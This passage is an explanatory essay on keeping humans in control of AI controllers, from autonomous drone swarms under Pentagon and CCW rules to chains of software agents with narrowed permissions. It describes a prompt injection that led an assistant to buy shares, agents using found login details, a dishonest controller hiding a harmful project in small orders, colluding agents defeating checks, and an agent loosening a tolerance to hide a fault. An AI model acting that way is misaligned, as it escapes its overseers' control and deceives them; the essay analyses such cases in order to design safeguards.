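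On a sensible reading of the directive, the controller and the drones together are an autonomous weapon system. An operator is a person, so an assignment from software doesn't count as selection by an operator. The Pentagon also generally uses "weapon system" to mean a weapon and the equipment it needs to work. The combination would need senior review because it is built to attack and none of the exemptions fits.

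But the Pentagon might never review the combination. It could buy the drones from one company as semi-autonomous weapons, which are exempt from review, and the controller from another company as planning software. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so the second company might argue that the policy doesn't apply to its product. A unit could then connect the drones to the controller without either having been reviewed, even though the resulting weapon should have been. This could easily happen, because the Pentagon wants its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator to work with existing vehicles after little modification.

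The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons can also apply when a human barely reviews the targets. Suppose the controller proposes twelve launchers as targets and the captain approves the list in 24 seconds, an average of two seconds each. She has still selected the targets, so the system needs no senior review as long as it has no mode for attacking without her approval. The friendly aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries in 2003 showed that formal approval can be a weak safeguard.

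One existing rule suits controllers well. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its radio link, it may attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. If its link were jammed, a controller covered by this rule could still attack the targets on the captain's list but could not add new ones.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would make it harder to keep a controller outside the rules. To count as autonomous under the directive, a weapon must be able to "select and engage" targets. The bill covers weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" them, so it would be harder to argue that a controller that only selects targets isn't autonomous. The bill's safety requirements also extend to semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend targets, so they would still apply to the system despite the captain's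 two-second approvals. A commander would have to review any attack on targets that nobody had authorised, and any substantial widening of the area. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill in June 2026, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The experts' text in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons there every year since 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on the elements of a possible "instrument", which could mean either a treaty or a voluntary declaration.

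Their text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as any set of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this older wording would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it.

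The new wording is looser. Sari describes a network in which one part spots a possible target, another confirms it and a third attacks, and the parts may swap roles as circumstances change. The captain's controller and drones would fit this description even if nobody had designed them as a single weapon. But the wording might also cover any sensor that could contribute to an attack, and governments might then have to legally review each one.

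According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also said that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not what its makers designed it to do. He added that a system still fits if a person sets only a category of target and leaves the system to choose within it. A "specific group of targets" is different, because the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for instance by identifying a particular formation.

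The table gives the most likely reading of both sets of rules for four versions of the captain's system, each of which can take only one kind of order.

| What the captain does | Pentagon directive | Experts' text |
|---|---|---|
| Marks three launchers, and the controller assigns drones to them | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside |
| Marks one convoy, and the controller shares out the trucks | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside |
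| Approves a list of launchers that the controller found | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside |
| Names a type of target and an area | Autonomous | Inside |

Neither set of rules includes the number of drones in its definition. If the captain marks a convoy, the classification is the same whether the controller sends two drones or two hundred, although two hundred would do far more damage if it were the wrong convoy.

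### What the experts took out

The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), came closer to dealing with this. Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a system could undertake autonomously. They should also ensure that a system could not "significantly" change its mission parameters without human intervention.

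The South Korean magazine article *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (Hankyoreh 21, 2026) compared the chair's June draft with the final report. It found that the final report had dropped the limit on the number of engagements and the requirement for a person to carry out or approve any substantial change to targets or mission parameters. These clauses would have constrained controllers more than almost any other weapon, because a controller can start many attacks at once and a planning controller changes its plan as it goes.

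The experts also changed "human judgement and control" in the June draft to "control and human judgement" in the final text. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and what precautions are feasible. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. Pakistan and Portugal were among the countries that wanted "human" to apply to both words, because otherwise a machine might supply the control. A government could argue that the captain exercised judgement when she gave her order, and that her controller has been exercising control ever since.

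### The decision of 21 November

The experts' text went to a review conference that ended early on Saturday, November 21. The parties gave the experts two years to develop rules by consensus but didn't decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, fairly describes this as the failure of an attempt to start treaty negotiations. Others, also fairly, presented it as the first agreement to write rules after 13 years of discussion.

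More than 100 states wanted a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led them and proposed finishing the negotiations in a year. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days of negotiation in both 2027 and 2028. The longer timetable was kept, but the commitment to negotiate a treaty was dropped. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single government can block them.

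The Guardian's account blames Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames the United States. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

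The United States also prefers existing law. In September it opposed a clause banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, arguing that existing prohibitions cover the matter. It later proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has recommended banning those that are too unpredictable or that target people, and limiting where, for how long and on what scale armies may use the rest. In its statement to the November conference, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC called on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". After the conference, it argued in a blog article, *Machines should not make life and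 death decisions* (2026), for a specific ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Under such a ban, the captain's controller could not target soldiers. It could perhaps still target rocket launchers, which usually have soldiers beside them, so negotiators would need to define "aimed at people".

### How loose should the wording be?

Governments that want flexible wording have some good arguments. A ship under missile attack can't wait for someone to approve each shot, but few people would let a drone over a market fire without that approval. A rule strict enough for the drone could leave the ship defenceless. Turkey argued in September that absolute predictability is an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. It was willing to accept the final report on the understanding that control need not be constant and direct in every phase of a weapon's use.

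Flexible wording may also be harder to evade. The experts' description covers the captain's controller because "operating together" is looser than "functionally integrated". If a treaty regulated exactly how each drone may choose its target, companies could move that choice into other software, and the drone would still comply.

Flexible wording, however, leaves each government to judge itself. If two armies bought the same controller, one could require a person to approve each target while the other required approval only of the mission, and both could call their level of judgement appropriate. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches" that would weaken international law. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The draft it was commenting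 on listed ways to maintain control but did not make clear that a weapon without such control was illegal.

One deletion suggests that vagueness wasn't always the real objection. The June draft required systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel complained that some of these terms were unclear. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham supplied definitions. Traceability, for example, meant keeping a record of what went into a system and what it did, so that people could reconstruct events. The experts deleted all four terms anyway. Pakistan had argued in the same session, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that people can't judge the effects of an attack in advance without predictability, or investigate it afterwards without traceability.

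A treaty could let each army choose the screens, training and staffing it uses to keep people in control, but require it to state before an attack how many targets the controlling AI may assign and who can raise that number. If a captain authorised twelve attacks and the AI found a thirteenth launcher, it would have to ask her before assigning a weapon to it. This rule would be awkward for missile defence, where nobody knows how many missiles will come, so defensive systems would probably need a separate one.

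A definition can also be based on what the user knows. Article 36 (2024), a British campaign group, quotes a description of autonomous weapons in which the user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. Under this test, the number of programs between the captain and the drone makes no difference. The 2024 draft that the group was commenting on also covered weapons needing "only nominal human input", and two seconds of input per launcher could fairly be described that way.

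### Tracking and tracing

Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) defined it more precisely by adapting a philosophical theory of moral responsibility. Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, is that people can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible.

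Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, and a system could fail both even if a hurried officer approves every one.

Suppose the captain has ordered the controller to spare civilians, and a family takes shelter next to a launcher after the controller has assigned a drone to attack it. The captain would call off the attack, but the drone has received only a target, so it attacks anyway. The chain fails the tracking condition because the controller had the captain's instruction but did not pass it on to the drone.

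A better controller could do well on this test by keeping a second drone watching the launcher, noticing the family and redirecting the attack within a second or two. A homing missile with no controller couldn't do that, and a captain following twelve video feeds might not notice in time. So an AI in the middle of the chain can improve tracking if it keeps watching and can call back the weapons it has sent.

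Tracing is harder to satisfy. The controller's developers know how it ranks possible targets, but they have never seen the valley. The drone's manufacturer knows that its camera sometimes mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher at dusk. The captain knows that fuel trucks use the valley road in the evening. Together they could have predicted an attack on a fuel truck, but none of them could have alone. Tracing requires at least one person who understands enough, so knowledge divided among them doesn't satisfy it.

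The captain would need to know what kinds of mistake the controller and drones make together, and under what conditions, but she wouldn't need to read the controller's code. Someone would have to test this controller with these drones and then train her on the results. Such testing is harder when a controller can take on new kinds of drone at short notice, because the army may be using a combination that nobody has tried.

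### Who answers for a machine's order?

International law places duties on states and people, not on machines. In September the US delegation objected to draft wording about the object of an attack "by" autonomous weapons, because weapons aren't persons and don't attack anyone, and proposed "by means of" instead. On this view, the controller's order to a drone is part of how the captain uses a weapon, not an order in the legal sense. Stop Killer Robots, on the opposite side of the debate, takes a similar position in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), insisting that chains of command "will and must always be human".

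This keeps responsibility with people, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular person can be convicted. Suppose the controller sends a drone at the fuel truck and kills its civilian driver. If the captain neither intended this nor had reason to foresee it, prosecutors may have no case against her. Under the military doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented, but the doctrine fits badly here because the controller is not a person and can't commit a crime. The state could still owe compensation for an unlawful attack.

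Schiff's bill would require the Pentagon to identify, for each engagement or class of engagements, a "designated commander" who is accountable however much the AI contributed. This would be the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. Someone would always be accountable, but that person might be a general responsible for thousands of attacks in places she had never heard of. She would know that others could hold her responsible, which is part of tracing, but she might not understand what the system was likely to do. The bill also requires her to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", but she wouldn't have time to do so for every attack.

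Making the captain solely responsible would have the opposite problem, because she knows the valley but didn't choose the controller. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for the order and limits she set, and the officers who approved the controller responsible for giving her a system she couldn't be expected to understand. To tell these faults apart, investigators would need a record of what the captain ordered and what the controller then assigned. The Senate bill would require detailed records of this kind, but the experts' final text no longer mentions traceability.

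## Proposals to limit the authority an agent can pass on

A record of what a controller assigned is much more useful if it also shows what people had allowed the controller to assign. The most detailed plans for setting and recording such limits come from civilian software. The main one is *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev and colleagues, which covers how a controller should split up a job, watch its subordinates, pass on permissions and answer for the results. They have not built or tested the design, and parts of it assume markets in which agents bid against one another for work.

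### Splitting a job into parts that someone can check

Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, in which a controller may hand over a task only if there is a precise way to check the result. If the task is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the controller keeps splitting it until each piece matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test. In the online shop, "make the checkout page faster" might become "make this database query return the same rows in under 50 milliseconds", which a program can test.

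Lean can check every piece of Anthropic's Fermat proof, so the proof suits this method well. Mollick's order to "polish" a set of virtual worlds doesn't, because someone still has to decide whether one manta ray looks better than another, however finely a controller splits the job. The DeepMind paper acknowledges that a subjective task typically needs a person to specify what counts as good and to give repeated feedback.

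A job can also fail when every part of it passes its own check. Suppose an office manager has agents organise a workshop for 30 people. One books a room with 30 seats, another orders 30 lunches and a third buys 30 train tickets. Each part passes, but the lunches go to the wrong building. Somebody has to check the whole job too, and often no program can do that check.

### More freedom for work that people can undo

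An agent's freedom should depend on how reversible and how critical its task is. Drafting an email is reversible, while sending one, deleting a database or making a financial trade is not. If a subordinate fails at a reversible task, the controller can give it to another agent. If the subordinate fails at an irreversible, highly critical task, Tomašev and colleagues want the work to stop at once or go to a person.

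However, someone has to classify each task as reversible or irreversible, and if the controller does it, one mistake weakens all the later checks. It would be safer for people to list the reversible actions in advance and have the software treat everything else as irreversible.

An agent's freedom would also depend on its record. Agents with a poor reputation would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a good one would work with little intervention. The paper acknowledges that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs. Even an honest record can mislead, because placing 10,000 small orders correctly shows little about how a controller will handle its first large one.

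Short, predictable and unimportant tasks would skip most of these procedures, because the overhead would outweigh their value. This exemption works poorly with contract-first decomposition, because the more finely a controller splits a job, the more of the pieces look short, predictable and unimportant. An exemption should therefore depend on the original job as well as the piece.

### Watching a subordinate's subordinate

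If agent A gives a job to agent B, and B gives part of it to agent C, A may be unable to monitor C. A and C may use different software, or B may keep its supplier's identity private. In the DeepMind design, B monitors C and sends A a cryptographically signed report. A sample report gives a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time that C used. A then has to judge only how well B monitors C, and an outside body could certify B's methods.

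The signature shows that the report came from B and that nobody altered it on the way, but it doesn't show that 0.87 is the right score. Tirole's production engineer could also have signed a misleading report.

Some checks don't depend on B's honesty. A could look for changes in files that all three agents share. C could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the data used, that C ran a given program correctly. This would work well for a payroll calculation on confidential salaries, but it takes extra computing and wouldn't help if B had told C to run the wrong program.

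### Orders that nobody questions

Tomašev and colleagues borrow two ideas from the study of human organisations to explain why subordinates may not object to a bad order.

An authority gradient is a gap in experience, ability or rank large enough to keep people from communicating properly. The term comes from aviation, where a junior pilot may notice the captain's mistake and keep quiet. The captain can also cause errors by leaving information out of an order on the assumption that the junior pilot already knows it. Likewise, a capable AI controller could give a weaker subordinate a job that is too hard or too vague, and the subordinate might attempt it anyway because it is trained to follow instructions.

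Employees have a zone of indifference, a range of orders they follow without weighing them, and AI agents have something similar. Safety training and system instructions set the boundary for a language model, which follows any order that doesn't trigger a refusal. A series of steps can therefore lead to harm even if no single step looks bad enough to refuse. Suppose the office manager wants the caterer to know about special diets. The controller asks a subordinate for "dietary details", the subordinate collects the staff's medical notes to be thorough, and a third agent emails them to the caterer.

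The paper proposes "dynamic cognitive friction" as a remedy: an agent would recognise when a request is technically safe but ambiguous enough to question, then challenge its controller or ask a person. The paper doesn't explain how to train an agent to do this. An agent that questioned a third of its orders would be of little use, and nobody knows how many bad orders would get past one that questioned fewer.

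The same paper recommends "steeper authority gradients" for irreversible tasks, presumably meaning tighter control from above. But it also describes steep gradients as discouraging subordinates from speaking up, and their silence would do the most harm in irreversible tasks. It would make more sense to give subordinates tight permissions and a standing instruction to raise objections.

### Five hundred euros, three folders and 24 hours

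Since subordinates may not object, software has to limit what they can do. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents hold permanent permissions for routine work. In a hospital or a power grid, an agent would get access only for the task at hand and only until it is done, with a person's approval where appropriate. An agent that delegates part of its work would be allowed to pass on only the permissions that part needs.

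Here is how this narrowing of permissions could work for the office manager's workshop.

| Who grants authority | Money | Folders | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to controller | €500 | Staff list, calendar, contracts | 24 hours |
| Controller to booking agent | €300 | Staff list | 2 hours |
| Booking agent to catering agent | €100 | None | 30 minutes |

The booking agent tells the catering agent to order 30 sandwiches, four of them vegetarian, so the catering agent doesn't need the staff list. If a fraudster sends the catering agent a fake invoice for €450, the payment fails because that agent can spend only €100 of the original €500. The fraudster can therefore get at most €100. Permissions can also cover particular operations, such as reading a file without changing it, and can specify whether an agent may take on subordinates at all.

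The paper suggests passing on such limits with tokens based on existing designs called Macaroons and Biscuits. A token is a piece of data that an agent shows to a service to prove what the agent may do. In a Macaroon, the issuer uses a secret key *K* to compute a code *s*₀ = *H*(*K*, token number), where *H* is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. Anyone holding the token can add a restriction *r*₁, such as "at most €300", by computing *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *r*₁) and passing on *s*₁ instead of *s*₀. The next holder adds "at most €100" in the same way. The service has *K*, so it can repeat the calculation and check whether the final code matches. The catering agent can't remove its €100 limit, because it never received the earlier code.

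### Three times 300 is 900

The controller could also give three booking agents €300 each. Each grant is smaller than the controller's own €500, so none breaks the narrowing rule, but together the agents can spend €900.

The manager could require the controller to divide the money, which would give each agent about €166. This is safe, but an agent that needs €250 for a room couldn't book it even if the other two spent only €50 each. A shared account works better. It deducts every purchase from a single balance of €500 and rejects any purchase the balance can't cover. Each agent also keeps its own limit of €300. The account has to check the balance and deduct the money in a single step, or two agents could both see €300 left and both spend it. An €80 lunch order also has to count against the limits of the catering agent, the booking agent and the controller.

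One of the main advantages of these tokens is that a service can check them without contacting anyone. The shared account removes this advantage. A token can't show what other agents have already spent, so every purchase needs a live connection to the account.

Permissions can be dangerous in combination, as when one agent can read customer records and another can send email. Tomašev and colleagues suggest writing the permission rules as code, so that an organisation can check the combined effect of many grants before any agent starts work. This check can catch only the combinations that someone has thought to forbid.

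### Expiry and revocation

A time limit should be a clock time rather than a duration. If a controller with 24 hours of permission waits 23 hours and then gives the booking agent two hours, the booking agent's permission outlasts the controller's by an hour. The payment service can prevent this by accepting a grant only while every grant above it is still valid.

Expiry ends an agent's permission to act but doesn't undo what the agent has done. If the catering agent signs up for a €90 weekly delivery, the first payment is within its limit, and the caterer may keep charging long after the workshop.

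Revocation means withdrawing authority early, along with any authority passed on from it. This can work down a chain if each grant carries its own number and the number of the grant it came from. If the manager cancels the booking agent's grant, the next time the catering agent tries to pay, the payment service follows the numbers back to the cancelled grant and refuses. The manager doesn't have to find the catering agent or even know that it exists. This would have helped the shop's engineer, who didn't know about the database agent.

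A service that checks tokens without contacting another system will accept a cancelled token until it expires, so short expiry times are a useful backup. If tokens last ten minutes and agents must renew them, a revoked agent can keep using its token for ten minutes at most.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose automatic "circuit breakers", which would cancel permissions down the whole chain if an agent's reputation dropped suddenly or a monitor flagged suspicious behaviour. But they could cancel only permissions that somebody had granted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used login details they had found, and the only way to stop that is to change the passwords.

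### Who authorised what

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an AI assistant that gets an email agent to send people highlights from a financial report. In most current systems, nobody would have explicitly authorised the email agent to read the report. The logs may show that one program called another, but not whether anyone had allowed it to. If three agents share an account, the logs can't distinguish between them.

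A useful entry for the workshop would record that the controller granted the booking agent €300 of the manager's €500, the booking agent granted the catering agent €100 of that, and the catering agent spent €80 on lunch. It should also state the purpose. O'Reilly points out that reading a report to summarise it for the finance director is much less risky than reading it to send figures to an outside company, even though the agent and the data are the same. Purpose is the hardest of these limits to enforce, because software can calculate how much an agent has spent but can only infer why it opened a file.

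Such a record also helps settle who is responsible. In the DeepMind design, each agent answers to the one above it for everything its subordinates do, and can't shift the blame to them. A long chain can still leave the user with nobody to hold responsible, so Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority.

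An agent has no money of its own, so a company would have to accept liability for it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) explains why this is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Human operators are careful partly because a bad decision could end their career. An AI agent has no career or reputation to protect, so the threat of liability can affect its actions only through controls the company builds beforehand, and without them liability matters mainly after the damage has occurred.

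The person in the chain can also become what the DeepMind paper calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who has no real control and is there to take the blame. This would happen to the office manager if she had to click "approve" on 40 bookings she had no time to read.

### What current standards lack

Several standards already let agents use tools, find one another and pay for things. The table combines criticisms of these standards by Tomašev and colleagues, O'Reilly and Kolhe (2026), in *Control the Chain, Secure the System*.

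| Standard | What it does | What it lacks for a chain of agents |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Opens a service to whoever holds the key | Any sign of which agent is using it, or why |
| OAuth | Lets a person give a program limited access to an account | A way to narrow access without going back to the issuer, and proof of who passed it on |
| MCP | Connects agents to tools and data | Rules for narrowing access as agents pass it on |
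| A2A | Lets agents find one another and exchange tasks | Proof that someone authorised a task, or checked it before an agent marked it complete |
| AP2 | Lets a person sign a spending limit for an agent | A check that the work is done before payment, and a way to claw money back |

The problem starts at the first handover, when agent A, which has received an OAuth token, passes work to agent B. B can reuse A's token, which gives it too much authority, or work without one, which leaves no record. Macaroons and Biscuits could supply what is missing, but Kolhe reported in March 2026 that no major identity provider supported either natively. Kolhe works for the identity company Okta and the O'Reilly article's author is developing a new protocol, so both have something to promote, but the DeepMind researchers found much the same gaps.

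O'Reilly also describes a simpler arrangement in which agents pass on requests without passing on authority. A payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent, and only the banking agent can move money. The banking agent only has to confirm that the request came from an authorised bookkeeper. Fewer agents then hold dangerous permissions, but the banking agent becomes a tempting target for anyone who wants to trick it into misusing its own valid authority. Security engineers call a program tricked in this way a "confused deputy".

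A demonstration that Kolhe describes shows why narrowing doesn't solve this problem. A financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The research agent returned a summary with hidden instructions, and the assistant bought ten shares while the user saw only the news. Kolhe presents narrower tokens as a remedy because they would keep the research agent from trading, but it was the assistant that made the trade, and it was entitled to. It would have helped more to have a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel that the agents can't reach, such as a message to the user's phone, which Kolhe also recommends.

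### Where a person should have to approve

One good place for an approval is just before a change takes effect in the real world. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman who ran the development of a healthcare practice's scheduling, payroll and note-taking software this way for at least six months. She had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't have built the software alone. One agent wrote the code and others reviewed it.

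She approved the plan for each feature before the agent began. After automated tests and a review by a separate agent, each change went to a private copy of the system where she could try it. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to its data. She also decided which lessons the agents could save for later sessions, so their notes couldn't pass on a bad habit unless she missed it.

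Reviewing each release takes far less time than approving each step. If agents make 2,000 edits a day, approving them all at 30 seconds each would take almost 17 hours. If those edits go into four releases, a reviewer can spend 20 minutes on each release and finish in 80 minutes.

Her approval was most useful for things she could see, such as a new page she could click through, but she couldn't tell by looking whether a backup would work. Several monitors confirmed only that steps in the backup process had happened, not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure. A report counted only the checks that had returned a result, so if 90 of 100 checks reported back and 88 of them passed, it would show a pass rate of 98%.

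In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. An automatic circuit breaker could make the same mistake across a whole chain of agents, so it should be able to pause agents but not repair or delete anything.

The operator learned to recreate faults to see whether her tests caught them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with outside security and privacy guidance and found that they already covered 69 of 84 items. That is impressive for someone without training, but it doesn't show that the system was secure. The study also covers only one case, with nothing to compare it to, and much of the evidence comes from the person who designed the process.

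The information an approver sees matters as much as the timing of the approval. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen a numerical tolerance so that the run finishes, but this would hide the fault that made it fail. An approver who sees only the request to "resubmit the job" has no reason to refuse, but might if she also saw the old and new tolerances. DeBardeleben's general rule is that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver and auditor.

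A forum of UK regulators takes a similar view of approvals. According to *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a summary of the forum's paper by the law firm Lewis Silkin, human involvement in significant decisions must be more than rubber-stamping, and businesses need clear thresholds for when an agent defers to a person.

### A ban on large swarms

Davenport (2026), who co-wrote a book on AI agents, wants governments to outlaw large swarms of agents. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, he says he thinks people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He cites the attack on Hugging Face and the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. OpenAI could not rule out that those agents had seen the data of a human researcher who was close to a solution.

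An inspector can check a cap by counting agents, which is much easier than judging their permissions and doesn't depend on what any agent reports. Davenport's number is also plausible, since most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three agents at once.

But the number of agents is a poor measure of danger. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked in sealed sandboxes and could do much less harm than one agent with access to a company's bank account. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risk grows with the control a user gives up, which would be a reason to limit autonomy instead. A cap on how many agents run at once is also easy to get around. A controller with nine subordinates could replace all of them every ten minutes and use 1,296 in a day.

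The law would also be hard to write. OpenAI meant its agents in July to work separately, so a ban on deliberate swarms would not have covered them. A ban on running more than ten agents at once would have, but it would also stop a company from using agents to answer 11 customers at the same time. It might be more useful to cap the number of agents under one controller that can spend money or change anything outside a sandbox. That would allow the Fermat project and still limit how far one bad order could spread.

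### The European Union's oversight rule

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to supply such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it "in a safe state". Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which Hawley diagnosed in the Patriot crews.

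The rule does not apply yet. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. An amending law came into force six days before that date, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The European Commission's timeline now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

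If a company uses a controller with ten subordinates to rank job applicants, stopping the system safely should mean stopping the subordinates too. Revoking authority all the way down the chain would be a natural way to do that. But Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't limit what authority the controller may pass on or how many subordinates it may have. It requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

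The article is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, if EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can lift it for police and for border control, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of such systems.

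*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. For example, a recruiter who knows about automation bias may still approve applications without reading them if there are 400 to approve by lunchtime.

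### Harm within the limits

Suppose all these limits work. The catering agent spends €95 of its €100, within its half hour, on sandwiches containing peanuts, and one of the guests has a peanut allergy. Narrowing the agent's authority has limited the cost of the order but not the harm. A check on the result would catch the mistake only if somebody had listed allergies among the requirements. A cap on the number of agents wouldn't help, because a single agent can make this mistake, and a list of irreversible actions might not include ordering lunch. A person approving the order might notice the peanuts if the screen showed the ingredients.

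The harm can also fall on someone who granted no authority. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, considers agents from different owners that bargain and help to set prices. Each may act within its permissions while the combined result hurts an outsider. He asks whether that person can reach anyone with the authority to put it right. Even if a log traced every action to its owner, perhaps none of those owners could fix the problem alone.

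Collusion defeats some of these proposals more easily than others. If the booking agent pays an inflated price and the agent that checks its work approves it, both the check and the signed report are worthless. The shared account still limits the loss, because two colluding agents can't spend more than the €500 in it. A cap of ten agents prevents a large conspiracy but not one between two agents. Reviewers from a different developer would help, but in the healthcare case the regular reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code.

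A dishonest controller is harder to deal with because, as Arora and colleagues warned, it could hide a harmful project by splitting it into small orders. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but their advice to split work into small, checkable pieces would increase it. A monitor that sees all the orders together is more likely to notice the project than any single subordinate is.

### Cost and tired approvers

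Checking costs money, and the DeepMind paper warns that safety could become a "luxury good" that only richer users can afford. Agents competing on price would also have an incentive to skip checks. The paper proposes making checks compulsory for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions and work with health data. Some checks cost very little: a spending limit in a token is almost free, and a shared account needs one database lookup per purchase. Cryptographic proofs and human attention are far more expensive, so it makes sense to save them for actions that people can't undo. A ban on large swarms would be cheap to enforce, but society would lose whatever the swarms could have done.

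Tomašev and colleagues expect people who receive too many requests to start approving them by habit, so they want the software to let routine work through and require a written reason only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. Suppose an approver catches 90% of bad requests when she reads ten a day, but only 50% when she reads 100. If software picks out the ten riskiest of the 100, and these include 80% of the bad ones, she catches 72% of the bad requests by reading only those ten, compared with 50% by reading all 100.

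The software needs a sensible way to decide what counts as risky. If the office manager only has to approve purchases over €50, an agent can spend €300 in seven smaller purchases without asking her. The threshold should apply to the running total, which the shared account already tracks.

People who only approve work may also lose the skill to judge it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving a person a task an agent could have done, to keep the person in practice. The office manager might plan one workshop in ten herself. Her company could also test her approvals the way the healthcare operator tested her software, by occasionally sending her a request she should refuse.
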